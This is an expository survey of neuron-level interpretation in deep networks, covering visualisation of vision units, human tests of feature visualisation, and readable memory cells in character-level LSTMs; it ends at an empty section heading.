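# Inspecting individual neurons in deep networks: from early visualisation to dissection

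## What a neuron's firing is and why researchers read neurons one at a time

Neuron-level interpretation is a branch of machine-learning research into what the individual components of a trained neural network respond to. A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by passing numbers through a series of layers. Training adjusts the weights inside the layers until the outputs are good enough. Because nobody writes down the rules the network follows, its builders end up with a program that works but no explanation of how. VGG-16, a widely studied image classifier, has 138 million learned weights and performs 19.6 billion arithmetic operations, as David Bau noted in his doctoral thesis, *Dissection of Deep Neural Networks* (2021).

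One approach is to watch a single component while the network handles many inputs, and look for what the inputs that activate it strongly have in common. This practice predates deep learning. Belinkov and Glass (2018), in *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing*, trace it to Jeffrey Elman, who around 1990 plotted the activity inside small recurrent networks and found that it tracked grammatical relations such as agreement. From about 2013, researchers in computer vision and language processing applied the same approach to much larger networks trained on real photographs and text.

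### Layers, neurons and activations

A layer takes in a list of numbers and produces a new list, in which each number is the output of one neuron. In *Neuron Interpretation*, Feucht and Bau (2024) give a toy layer of three neurons that receives the numbers 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. The first neuron has the weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01. It multiplies each input by the matching weight and adds the results, giving 0.068 − 0.008 + 0.606 = 0.666. It then applies an activation function to this sum. Here the function is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero.

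| Neuron | Weights | Weighted sum | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.34, −0.02, 1.01 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 2 | −1.22, −0.03, 3.05 | 1.57 | 1.57 |
| 3 | −3.33, −4.50, −0.92 | −3.02 | 0 |

The number in the last column is the neuron's activation, and researchers say the neuron "fires" at that value. The word comes from biology and is slightly misleading, because a brain cell sends out discrete spikes, while an artificial neuron outputs a continuous value, which in some networks can be negative.

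A network's weights stay fixed after training, but its activations change with every input. Suppose the third input drops from 0.6 to 0. The second neuron's sum falls to −0.26 and its activation to zero, which shows that this neuron depends on the third input. In a toy layer, one can see this from the weights. Deep inside a real network, the third input is the output of another neuron whose meaning nobody knows, so researchers can learn very little from the weights alone. They therefore run the network over a large dataset, store each neuron's activation for every input, and study the record. The inputs that produce a neuron's highest activations are called its top-activating examples.

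### What counts as a neuron

The word covers different things in different networks, and the differences matter when one compares studies.

A convolutional network, the usual design for images in these years, uses small filters. Each filter is a set of weights that the network applies at every position in the picture, producing a grid of numbers that are high where the filter's pattern is present. Researchers call this grid a channel or a feature map. Most studies count the whole channel as one neuron, or unit. In *Network Dissection*, for example, David Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) treated one layer of the image classifier AlexNet as 256 units because it has 256 channels. Strictly speaking, each channel holds many identical neurons, each covering a different part of the picture, and Feucht and Bau note that some researchers use "neuron" only for a single position. Counting by channel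 is useful because the map shows where in the picture a unit fires as well as how strongly.

A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator, which turns a list of random numbers into a picture, against a second network that tries to tell the generator's pictures from real ones. *GAN Dissection* (David Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) examined convolutional generators, so the neurons are again channels. A generator computes in the opposite direction from a classifier, so its units fire before the picture exists. A unit may therefore help cause a tree to appear, rather than respond to one already in the picture as a classifier's unit does.

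A language model predicts the next word, or the next character, from the text before it. Until transformers took over, most neural language models were recurrent networks, which read one word at a time and carry forward a list of numbers called the hidden vector. At each step *t* the network computes a new hidden vector from the current word and the previous hidden vector:

*h*ₜ = RNN(*x*ₜ, *h*ₜ₋₁)

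Each number in the vector is the activation of one neuron. A neuron has one activation per word, and these form a trace that rises and falls along the text.

The studies of recurrent networks mostly used a variant, the long short-term memory network or LSTM, which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber introduced in 1997. An LSTM keeps two vectors: the hidden vector *h*, and a memory vector *c* whose entries are called cells. Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, write the update of a cell as follows:

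*c*ₜ = *f* × *c*ₜ₋₁ + *i* × *g*

*h*ₜ = *o* × tanh(*c*ₜ)

The network recomputes *f*, *i*, *o* and *g* at every step from the current input and the previous hidden vector. The first three are gates, numbers between 0 and 1. The forget gate *f* sets how much of the old memory is kept, the input gate *i* sets how much new content is added, and the output gate *o* sets how much of the cell passes to the hidden vector. The new content *g* lies between −1 and 1, and the function tanh maps any number into that range.

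If a cell holds 0.9 and *f* stays at 1 and *i* at 0, it still holds 0.9 a hundred characters later, which is how an LSTM could keep track of being inside a quotation. When *f* drops to 0, the memory is gone. The matching entry of the hidden vector also depends on the output gate *o*. For the same cell, it is 0.72 when *o* is 1 and 0.04 when *o* is 0.05. The cell and hidden values of the same neuron can therefore differ considerably, and researchers have to choose which to inspect. Karpathy and his co-authors coloured their text by tanh(*c*). Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues (2016) built a tool, *LSTMVis*, that accepts either vector, and found the cell states easier to work with.

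Translation systems of the period joined two such networks, an encoder that turned the source sentence into one vector per word and a decoder that wrote the translation from those vectors. In *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, Anthony Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018) recorded the encoder's top layer, whose 500 neurons each produce one value per word.

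The transformer, the design behind today's large language models, processes the words of a text in parallel. It alternates attention layers, which move information between words, with feed-forward layers, which work on each word's vector separately. A feed-forward layer projects the vector to a longer list of numbers, applies a non-linear function to each number, and projects the result back down. The entries in the longer list are the feed-forward neurons, and there are typically four times as many of them as entries in the original vector, according to *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). Each neuron has one set of weights that determines when it fires and a second set, a vector, that the layer adds to its output in proportion to how strongly the neuron fires. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) proposed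 calling the first set a key and the second a value, and conjectured that the key matches a pattern in the text and the value represents the words likely to come next.

Language researchers often use "neuron" more loosely. *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, 2021) applies the word to any single dimension of any component's output. By this definition, a layer block of BERT-base, a transformer for language, has 768 neurons. Counting feed-forward neurons instead, at the usual ratio of four per output dimension, would give 3,072 for the same block.

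### Probes, ablation and insertion

Researchers start by looking at activations, but they also often use three other tools. Each relates neurons to a concept, which is a property that people can name, such as "tree" or "past tense".

A probe is a simple classifier that learns to predict a labelled property, such as whether a word is a noun, from a network's activations. Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, trained probes and used the learned weights to rank neurons. If a probe does well, the activations contain the information, but the network may not use it. Belinkov and Glass cite a case where a network seems not to make full use of the information in its activations. Vanmassenhove and colleagues could predict tense from a translation encoder's vectors about 90% of the time, but the system's translations had the correct tense only 79% of the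 time.

Ablation comes closer to showing how the network uses a neuron. The experimenter sets the neuron's activation to zero or another constant, runs the rest of the network normally and measures any loss in performance. Language papers often call this erasure or masking. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) applied it to image classifiers to find out what a single unit contributes. In insertion, the experimenter instead forces a neuron to a high activation and observes what the network adds. *GAN Dissection* treats a set of units as causing an object if the object appears when the experimenter forces those units on and disappears when the experimenter forces them off.

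Both interventions are harder to use when several neurons perform a function together, because there are so many possible combinations. A layer of 512 units contains 130,816 possible pairs and too many larger groups to test. Much of the work therefore went into ranking neurons first.

### One neuron or many

Researchers using these methods did not know in advance whether a single neuron carries information that is meaningful by itself or whether the information is spread over many neurons. In a local representation, each concept has its own neuron. In a distributed representation, many neurons jointly represent each concept, and each neuron helps represent many concepts.

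Suppose two neurons represent trees and cars. In a local code, a tree gives the activations (1, 0) and a car gives (0, 1), so each neuron corresponds to one object. In a distributed code, a tree might give (0.7, 0.7) and a car (0.7, −0.7). The next layer can still separate the two, since a neuron there with weights 0.7 and 0.7 gets 0.98 for a tree and 0 for a car. But an investigator who records only the first neuron sees 0.7 for both. The second neuron is positive for trees and negative for cars, so it distinguishes them only when they appear separately. When a picture contains both, the activations add up to (1.4, 0), and the second neuron reads 0 even though a tree is present.

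The two codes hold the same information, so we cannot tell from a network's accuracy which one it uses. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found that, by the methods they tried, individual units in the high layers of image networks were no more meaningful than random mixtures of units. This suggested to them that the meaning lies in the space of activations as a whole. It is a serious objection to reading neurons one at a time, because a neuron's top-activating examples could look coherent even if those of a random mixture looked just as coherent. David Bau and his colleagues later tested the claim in *Network Dissection* and rejected it.

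There is some reason to expect single neurons to matter, because the activation function acts on each neuron's sum separately, so how information is laid out across neurons affects the network. This reason is weaker for the 768 outputs of a BERT block, which do not pass through such a function one by one. It also supports expecting only *some* alignment between neurons and concepts, and in practice the degree of alignment seems to vary. Sajjad and colleagues distinguish focused neurons, which learn a single concept, from group neurons, which represent a concept in combination with others. Some neurons are also polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) describes such neurons as one of the main reasons for studying directions, which are weighted combinations of neurons, instead of individual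 neurons.

Neuroscientists have had the same argument about brains for decades. The neuron doctrine, which Horace Barlow set out in 1972, holds that a few cells represent each element of perception, but the prevailing view now is that large populations do. In 2005 Quiroga and colleagues reported a human neuron that fired for photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her and her printed name. Feucht and Bau note that one of the study's authors has since come to doubt this line of work. Bau's thesis leans towards a compromise called sparse coding, in which a small number of neurons fire for any one thing.

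An artificial network at least allows a direct test, since an investigator can record every neuron on any input and switch off any that look interesting. Researchers also have practical motives. Dalvi and colleagues hoped to shrink models by removing unimportant neurons, and to reduce bias by finding neurons that respond to attributes such as gender.

### The main studies

Citations in this field need some care. "Bau et al. 2018" can mean David Bau's paper on image generators or Anthony Bau's on machine translation, both from November 2018. Both are also cited as 2019, the year of their conference publication. Strobelt and his co-authors posted *LSTMVis* as a preprint in June 2016 and revised it in October 2017, and the journal issue followed in 2018. The paper by Dalvi and colleagues appeared as a preprint in December 2018 and as a conference paper in 2019.

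| Year | Study | Network | What the study recorded | What it added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Szegedy and colleagues | Image classifiers | High-layer units and random mixtures of them | The claim that single units are not special |
| 2015 | Karpathy and colleagues | Character-level LSTM language models | Memory-cell values, as tanh(*c*) | Readable cells, for example for quotations and line length |
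| 2016 (also 2017, 2018) | Strobelt and colleagues | LSTMs, mainly language models | Cell or hidden values over time | Interactive search for repeated firing patterns |
| 2017 | David Bau and colleagues | Image classifiers and self-supervised image networks | The activation map of every convolutional unit | A score for how well each unit matches labelled concepts |
| 2018 | Zhou and colleagues | Image classifiers | Accuracy after ablation of single units | Evidence on what one unit contributes to classification |
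| 2018 | David Bau and colleagues | GAN image generators | Channel maps, and images after intervention | Ablation and insertion of objects in generated scenes |
| 2018 | Anthony Bau and colleagues | 18 LSTM encoder-decoder models | 500 encoder neurons per word | Ranking by agreement between models; steering of translations |
| 2018 (also 2019) | Dalvi and colleagues | LSTM translation and language models | Hidden values for each word | Ranking of neurons by linguistic labels |

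## Finding the images that make a vision neuron fire

To find out what a vision neuron responds to, investigators need pictures that make it fire. They can search a dataset for the pictures that activate the neuron most, or synthesize a picture by starting from random noise and adjusting the pixels until the activation is high. Unlike a search, which is limited to the dataset, synthesis can produce patterns that no photograph contains. Much of the argument about these methods is over whether this helps investigators or misleads them.

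### Searching a dataset

A convolutional unit produces a map of activations for each image, so researchers usually record only the map's highest value and its position. They then sort the images by this value and keep the highest-ranked ones, perhaps nine or sixty, as the unit's top-activating examples. Each position in the map depends on a limited region of the image, called its receptive field, so researchers can also crop each image to the region that produced the highest value.

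Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, saw several problems with interpreting a unit from the images that activate it most. It is unclear how many images to keep or how to work out what they have in common. Often only part of an image drives the activation, and it is hard to tell which part. If a unit's top nine images all show dogs on lawns, the unit could be responding to the dogs or to the lawns.

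Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, dealt with the question of which part matters by projecting a single activation back down to the pixels. Their "deconvolutional" procedure works as follows:

1. Run the image through the network, pick one activation and set all others in that layer to zero.
2. Undo the pooling. Max pooling shrinks a map by keeping only the largest value in each small region, which loses the position of that value. Zeiler and Fergus record these positions, which they call switches, on the way up and use them to put the values back in place on the way down.
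3. Set negative values to zero, as the network's own ReLU does.
4. Apply the layer's own filters, flipped vertically and horizontally.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for each layer below until the pixels are reached.

The resulting projection looks like a fragment of the original image in which the structures that contributed most to the activation stand out. Because the switches come from one image, the projection explains the unit's response to that image only. Zeiler and Fergus therefore showed nine projections per unit, one for each of the nine images that activated it most strongly.

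In their eight-layer ImageNet classifier, units in layer 2 responded to corners and to combinations of edges and colours. Layer 3 had units for textures, such as mesh patterns, and for text. Layer 4 was more specific, with units for dog faces and birds' legs. Layer 5 had units for whole objects, such as keyboards and dogs, in many poses. For one layer-5 unit, the nine image patches seemed to have little in common until the projections showed that the unit was responding to the grass in the background.

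They checked the method by sliding a grey square over test images. A unit's activity dropped sharply when the square covered the structure shown in its projection, but they showed this for only three images. In one of them, the most active unit responded to people's faces, while the classifier's answer depended on the dog. So even correctly identifying what the most active unit responds to may not explain the network's decision.

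The pictures also helped engineers improve a network's design. Pictures of the first two layers of an earlier network revealed gaps in the range of patterns its filters covered, as well as artefacts from moving the filters four pixels at a time. Zeiler and Fergus shrank the filters from 11 × 11 to 7 × 7 pixels and halved the step, and classification improved. However, *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) reported that the method does not always work well without max pooling, and that it produced no sharp, recognisable structure for the higher layers of the paper's own network.

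### Object detectors in a network trained to name scenes

Dog units in ImageNet classifiers are not very surprising, because these networks learn from object labels. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) looked for object units in a network trained without object labels. They compared two networks with the same architecture. Places-CNN learned to classify 205 kinds of scene, such as bedroom or art gallery, from 2.4 million images and reached 50.0% accuracy. ImageNet-CNN learned to classify 1,000 object categories from 1.3 million images and reached 57.4%.

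In an early experiment, the researchers started with a picture that Places-CNN classified correctly and deleted one labelled object at a time, always choosing the one whose removal least reduced the score for the correct scene category, until the network misclassified the scene. A bed remained in 87% of the reduced bedroom images, and a bookcase in 96% of the reduced bookstore images.

They then measured what each unit responds to, again by covering parts of images. From a pool of 200,000 images, they took those that activated the unit most and made about 5,000 copies of each, with a random 11 × 11 patch covering a different spot in every copy. A large change in activation showed that the covered spot mattered. They centred the resulting maps on the unit's peak and averaged them to estimate its actual receptive field. In pool5, the final layer of channel maps, the architecture allows a field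 195 pixels wide, but the measured fields in Places-CNN averaged 72. That is about a seventh of the area, so cropping images to the theoretical field would keep a lot of irrelevant content.

Paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk labelled the units. For each unit, a worker saw the 60 images that activated it most, segmented to show the region responsible. The worker described the common theme in their own words, marked the images that did not fit, and placed the theme in one of six groups, from simple elements and colours up to whole scenes. The researchers also planted three images with strongly negative scores, which the worker had to reject before submitting. A unit's precision was the percentage of images that fitted its theme. Around 60% of the units in each layer passed the 75% precision threshold.

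In pool5 of Places-CNN, 15 units detected buildings, nine detected people and six detected lamps, each responding most strongly to a different type of lamp. In the same layer of ImageNet-CNN, 15 units detected dogs. Places-CNN mostly had units for objects that help to tell scenes apart. The number of units per object correlated more strongly with how often that object was the most informative one for recognising a scene (0.84) than with how common the object was (0.54).

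This is good evidence that a network can develop object detectors without being trained on object labels, but weaker evidence that the whole layer consists of them, since 115 of the 256 units in pool5 did not detect objects. The precision figure also covers only the 60 images that activated each unit most strongly, so a "lamp" unit might respond moderately to many other things. And because the workers labelled only single units, the study could not test the claim by Szegedy and colleagues that random mixtures of units look just as meaningful.

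### Synthesising an image

Erhan and colleagues proposed treating the search for a neuron's preferred input as an optimisation problem, which they called activation maximisation. With the network's weights fixed, they looked for the image *x* that gives the highest activation *h*(*x*) among all images of a given overall size ρ:

*x*\* = arg max *h*(*x*), subject to ‖*x*‖ = ρ

The limit on size is necessary because a neuron's weighted sum can grow indefinitely as its inputs grow. The toy neuron with weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01 had an activation of 0.67 for the inputs 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. Doubling the inputs doubles the activation, so without a limit there is no best input. Among inputs of the same size as the original (a norm of 0.75), the best is the weights scaled down to that size, 0.24, −0.01 and 0.71, which gives an activation of 0.80.

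Deeper in a network there is no such shortcut, so the experimenter has to search for the image step by step. They start with random pixels and compute the gradient, which measures how much a small change in each pixel would raise the activation. They adjust all the pixels slightly in the direction of the gradient, rescale the image to the allowed size, and repeat until the activation stops rising by much. Training uses the same kind of calculation to change the weights instead of the images.

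Erhan and colleagues tried this on two kinds of network trained without labels, using 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits and 12 × 12 pixel patches of natural images. They started from nine random images per unit and were surprised that most runs ended at roughly the same pattern. Some third-layer units trained on digits responded most strongly to digit-like shapes, and some units trained on natural patches responded most strongly to corners. The patterns were also mostly specific to one unit. But with 20 × 20 pixel patches, the runs no longer ended at a single pattern, and the researchers suspected that the method had worked only because their images were so simple.

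Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, applied it to a network close to AlexNet, whose input is 227 × 227 pixels in three colours, or 154,587 numbers. With so many numbers to adjust, gradient ascent easily finds images that excite a neuron but look like nothing: extreme pixel values, fine repetitive texture, and copies of a motif with no overall structure. Researchers therefore add a regulariser *R*, a penalty on images unlike natural ones:

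*x*\* = arg max (*a*(*x*) − *R*(*x*))

Here *a*(*x*) is the neuron's activation. In practice Yosinski and colleagues replaced the penalty with a clean-up operation *r*, which they applied after each step of size η:

*x* ← *r*(*x* + η ∂*a*/∂*x*)

They used four such operations. The first shrinks all pixel values slightly, to stop a few extreme pixels from dominating. The second blurs the image to remove fine texture. The third sets pixels with small values to zero, and the fourth does the same to pixels that contribute little to the activation, so that only the main object remains. The researchers tried 300 random combinations of settings and picked four that complemented each other. The resulting images are far more recognisable, showing wheels, eyes and faces. But the researchers chose the settings by looking at the pictures, so it is hard to say how much of the clarity comes from the neuron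 and how much from the clean-up.

Yosinski and colleagues also released a program that shows every channel's activations live as a user moves objects in front of a webcam. The nine images that most activated one channel in the fifth layer were all human faces, but the channel also fired for the faces of a cat and a lion. Another channel's top nine images were of dogs, but it also responded to flowers on a blanket. The synthetic images for this second channel partly showed the flowers, which someone looking only at the nine photographs would have missed.

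Later methods used stronger regularisers. *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* used a trained image generator to guide the search, and its images looked almost real. This realism makes the attribution problem worse, because a convincing detail may come from the generator rather than the neuron.

### Do the images help people predict a neuron?

For a decade, researchers judged synthetic images mainly by eye. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested them on people. Participants saw nine reference images that strongly activated one channel of the classifier GoogLeNet and nine that activated it least, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. With synthetic references, ten participants were right 82% of the time, compared with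 50% for guessing. With natural photographs, which the researchers had included as a simple baseline, they were right 92% of the time and answered faster. In a second experiment with 23 people, accuracy was 72% with synthetic images and 91% with natural ones. Experts did no better than lay people, and participants did not do significantly better on channels hand-picked for their clarity than on random ones.

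Photographs arguably have an unfair advantage when the test images are photographs too. Borowski and colleagues replied that people want to explain how networks handle natural inputs, which seems right to me when the goal is to audit a classifier.

 

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) repeated the test on nine networks and 767 units, collecting more than 130,000 responses. For every network, participants did better with photographs than with synthetic images. They were right about 80% of the time with photographs, and newer and larger networks did no better than GoogLeNet.

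These scores came from an easy version of the task, in which the two test photographs were the ones that activated the unit most and least in the whole dataset. For two of the networks, the researchers also used test images with slightly less extreme activations, starting at the 99th percentile. Accuracy with photographs fell sharply, and accuracy with synthetic images fell almost to chance. This suggests that people learn mostly about a unit's most extreme responses, even from a good set of top-activating examples.

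In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) exposed a flaw in this test with a control experiment. They replaced the strongly activating references with images from the middle of the ranking, which carry almost no information about the unit. Participants should have dropped to 50%, but they scored 60.0% on ResNet-50 and 53.6% on a vision transformer, ViT-B/32. Apparently, they could rule out the wrong answer by working out what the unit does not respond to. ResNet-50 had the higher raw score in the original test, but the transformer scores higher relative to these baselines.

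The flaw undermines comparisons between networks more than the comparison between photographs and synthetic images. Borowski and colleagues also ran a version without the weakly activating references, which makes elimination harder, and photographs still did better than synthetic images, by 73% to 64% with a single reference image.

Colin and colleagues replaced the two-way choice with harder tasks, asking participants to click where a feature fires in a new image and to describe the feature in words. They tested combinations of neurons instead of single ones, and showed participants synthetic images, photographs and heatmaps together, so their results do not show which kind of image helps more. Participants' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. Of the six transformers tested, they were most confident about the features of DINOv2, where their clicking score was lowest.

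Synthesis methods have meanwhile improved. In a study with 58 participants, *VITAL* (2025) produced images that people described more accurately than those of MACO, a strong earlier method, although photographs are a harder baseline to beat than MACO.

### Can a synthetic image mislead?

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that a neuron's synthetic image can be entirely unrelated to its behaviour on photographs. They built a unit that responds to feathers in photographs but whose synthetic image shows a donut. The unit receives signals from a feather unit and a donut unit. A small added classifier blocks the donut signal when the input is a photograph and the feather signal when the input looks synthetic. Because activation maximisation starts from noise, its input looks synthetic at every step, and the gradient leads only towards donuts.

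Applying this trick to the whole last layer of GoogLeNet lowered its accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%. A different trick, which needs no classifier, gave all 512 units in one layer of ResNet-50 nearly the same synthetic image and left accuracy unchanged. It works because synthetic images usually produce much higher activations than any photograph, so an added unit can stay inactive on photographs but determine the result of synthesis.

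Both tricks require tampering with the network, which is a concern for an auditor who distrusts the developer but not for most research. Geirhos and colleagues therefore also examined ordinary networks. If the synthetic image for a "cat" unit captures what the unit responds to in photographs, it should activate many of the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do. They found that synthetic images activate largely different units. This may partly explain why photographs helped people more in the prediction tests.

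Geirhos and colleagues also proved that synthetic images can be guaranteed reliable only if the investigator already knows a lot about the network's structure. The proof does not show that the images usually mislead, and they still consider them useful. A synthetic image can suggest what a neuron responds to, such as the flowers that the nine dog photographs did not reveal, and the investigator can then test the suggestion on real photographs.

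## Reading a recurrent language model's cells character by character

A vision neuron responds to a whole picture at once, so investigators can sort pictures by how strongly it fires. A cell in a recurrent language model takes a new value after every character, and the moments when the value changes are often the most informative. Karpathy and colleagues therefore printed ordinary text and coloured each character by the value of one cell. They wanted to find out whether training on real text produces cells with a recognisable function, such as tracking whether the text is inside quotation marks. It is easy to write down weights that would make a memory cell do this, but as far as they knew, nobody had shown that training produces such a cell.

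### The networks and their texts

They trained character-level models on two texts: Tolstoy's *War and Peace*, which has 3,258,246 characters of almost plain English, and 6,206,996 characters of highly structured C code from the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. The networks received only the characters, with no labels for words, lines or quotations.

The study compared plain recurrent networks, LSTMs and gated recurrent units (GRUs), which are simpler than LSTMs and have gates but no separate memory cell. Each design was tested in several sizes, with one, two or three layers. The one-layer LSTMs had 64, 128, 256 or 512 cells, and the largest had about 1.3 million weights. LSTMs and GRUs did about equally well, and both clearly beat the plain networks. The cells shown came from the best LSTM for each text.

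### Cells with a readable role

The colours run from red, where tanh(*c*) is −1, to blue, where it is +1.

One cell acts as a line-length counter. Its value is high at the start of a line and falls slowly with each character until the next line break. The novel has a line break roughly every 70 characters, so a network can predict the breaks better if it tracks the distance from the last one. The LSTM's update rule can easily produce this decline. If the cell starts each line at 1 and the forget gate stays at 0.98, the displayed value falls from 0.76 to 0.24 over 70 characters, and a low value can then raise the probability of a line break. The real cell may count in some other way, since the colours show only its value.

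Another cell turns on inside quotations. This is harder than it looks, because in plain text the opening and closing marks are often the same character, so the cell has to turn on at the first and off at the second. An LSTM can do this because its gates depend on the previous hidden vector as well as the current character. Here is one way it could work:

1. The forget gate drops to 0 at every quotation mark, which erases the old value.
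2. The input gate opens at a quotation mark only if the cell's previous output was low. At the first mark it therefore writes a 1 into the cell.
3. At every other character, the forget gate is 1 and the input gate is 0, so the cell keeps its value.
4. At the second mark, the forget gate erases the 1. The previous output was high, so the input gate stays shut and the cell is left at 0.

Other cells follow the structure of program code. One is active inside the parentheses after the word "if", where programmers write the condition to check. Another turns on inside comments and quoted strings. A third becomes more active as the code is indented more deeply, so it stores a quantity.

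### Holding a value for longer than training reaches back

Training adjusts a recurrent network's weights by tracing each prediction error back through the earlier steps that contributed to it. Tracing every error back to the start of the text would take far too long, so researchers set a limit, which was 100 characters in this study. An error at a closing quotation mark could therefore change how the network treated the opening mark only if the two were at most 100 characters apart. The quote cell nevertheless stayed on through a quotation of about 230 characters.

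The network could not have learned to do this directly from long quotations. Karpathy and colleagues suggest that such cells develop on short passages and then generalise to longer ones. This is plausible because an LSTM applies the same weights at every step, and a rule like "keep the value until the next quotation mark" does not depend on distance.

Their record of training fits this explanation. They compared the LSTM with simple networks given only the last few characters. Early in training, the LSTM's predictions were most like those of the one-character network, and later like those of the two-, three- and four-character networks. However, this comparison covers the whole network's predictions, so it does not show how the quote cell developed.

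*Training and Analyzing Deep Recurrent Neural Networks* (Hermans and Schrauwen, 2013) had already hinted at such long memory. Hermans and Schrauwen trained five-layer recurrent networks on Wikipedia, using sequences of 250 characters, and plotted how much each layer contributed to predicting a closing parenthesis 296 characters after the opening one. When they removed the top layer's contribution to the output, the network wrote word-length strings of syllables. When they removed the bottom layer's contribution instead, it soon produced long runs of rare characters.

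That analysis assigned roles to layers of about 700 neurons each. In 1991, Elman had also studied many neurons together, using principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of neurons whose activity varies most. This method suits a distributed representation, but it cannot show whether any single neuron has its own role.

### Evidence from the gates and the predictions

A coloured passage shows that a cell's value follows a pattern in the text. Karpathy and colleagues also measured the gates and the predictions to find out whether the networks rely on long-range memory.

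The researchers called a gate left-saturated when its value was below 0.1 and right-saturated when it was above 0.9. A right-saturated forget gate preserves most of the cell's memory from one character to the next. Several cells had forget gates that were right-saturated almost all the time. No cell had a forget gate that was consistently left-saturated, so none discarded its memory at every step. Gates in the first layer were saturated much less often, and the researchers could not explain why.

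The 0.9 threshold is too low to show that a cell has very long memory. With a forget gate of exactly 0.9 and no new input, a cell keeps 12% of its value after 20 characters and almost nothing after 100. To keep half its value over 230 characters, the gate would have to average about 0.997. The gate measurements are therefore consistent with cells that hold information for hundreds of characters, but cells with much shorter memories could produce them too.

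The second comparison was with a 20-gram model, which predicts the next character from how often each character followed the same 20 characters, or a shorter string, in the training text. The measure for both kinds of model was cross-entropy loss (lower is better), which is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the character that came next.

| Text | 20-gram model | Best LSTM | Best GRU |
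|---|---|---|---|
| *War and Peace* | 1.195 | 1.082 | 1.077 |
| Linux kernel | 0.889 | 0.840 | 0.829 |

The paper's main comparison uses losses of 1.077 for the novel and 0.84 for the code. The first figure comes from a GRU, which lacks the separate memory cells being examined, but the best LSTM is almost as good. On the novel, a typical probability for the correct character was about 34% for the LSTM and 30% for the 20-gram model. On the code, it was 43% against 41%. The 20-gram model took up 3 gigabytes, compared with 11 megabytes for the largest networks. Karpathy and colleagues call the networks' better predictions only weak evidence for memory beyond 20 characters, because the 20-gram model used a technique designed for words that may not be ideal for characters.

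Karpathy and colleagues found that, on the code, the LSTM had its largest advantages in predicting characters such as closing braces, brackets, semicolons and tabs. On the novel, its largest advantages included those on line breaks and quotation marks, which a line-length cell and a quote cell would help to predict.

Closing braces provide a direct test of memory over distance, because the two braces around a block of C code can be hundreds of characters apart. For pairs up to 20 characters apart, the LSTM was only slightly better than the 20-gram model at predicting the closing brace. Beyond that distance, the opening brace is outside the 20-gram model's context, and the probability it gave to the closing brace stayed roughly constant. The LSTM's advantage grew with distance up to about 60 characters and then slowly shrank. Its memory for braces therefore fades with distance, which a reader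 might not expect from the single 230-character quotation.

The LSTM could keep track of a general state, such as being inside a quotation, but it made poor use of the particular words it had just processed. If it failed to predict the letters of a name such as "Mary" at the first mention, it nearly always failed at the second as well, even when the two were only a few words apart.

Larger networks did not help much with long-range dependencies. Karpathy and colleagues counted a prediction as an error when the network gave the correct character a probability below 0.5. A network with 26 times as many weights made about 44,000 fewer errors on the novel. A model using at most the last nine characters could have avoided about 36,000 of those 44,000 errors. Long-range cells therefore probably explain little of the larger network's improvement, although they may still matter for the characters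 that depend on them.

### How many cells are readable?

Karpathy and colleagues picked the cells by eye and did not report how many they had looked at or how many had a readable role. Karpathy separately estimated that about 5% of cells had one and said that a large portion did nothing interpretable. In a layer of 512 cells, 5% would be about 26. This informal impression is hard to compare with counts from other studies.

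The paper also does not measure how reliable the cells are. A passage in which the quote cell is on inside every quotation and off elsewhere is persuasive, but the cell might behave differently in others. Labelling every character in a test text as inside or outside a quotation would make it possible to measure how often the cell agrees. The researchers did not ablate any cells either. If they had set the quote cell to zero and the network had stopped closing its quotations, this would have shown that the network depends on the cell. Without that test, the network may not need the cell, because other cells may store the same information.

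*Representation of linguistic form and function in recurrent neural networks* (2016) describes a more systematic way to find readable neurons, adapting to text the vision research method of looking at the images that most strongly activate a neuron. The researchers ranked the words in a collection of image captions by how strongly they activated a given neuron in their network, and read the top-ranked words along with the words just before them.

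One part of the network predicted an image from its caption, and another predicted the next word. A neuron in the image part responded to home electronics, such as phones, remotes and cables. A neuron in the next-word part responded to a vehicle followed by a verb of motion, as in "other cars driving".

To find neurons with a grammatical role, the researchers also trained a probe to predict each word's grammatical function from the neurons' activations, the word itself and the neighbouring words. Because the probe already had the words, it gave a large weight only to neurons that added information. One neuron that stood out responded to "his", "her" and "their", and another to "and" and "or". Some carried information forward to the next word. For example, one was highly active after phrases that need an object, such as "lots of" and "in front of".

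This ranking treats every neuron the same way, although the researchers still chose which ones to present. Like top-activating photographs, it shows little about moderate activations. *LSTMVis* later let users search for patterns in how cells change over time.

Several neurons can also share one readable function. In 2016 Shi, Knight and Yuret studied how translation systems produce sentences of the right length, and found that a group of hidden units jointly controls length. Someone looking only for a single counter, like the one in the model trained on *War and Peace*, could miss such a group.

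### A single unit for sentiment

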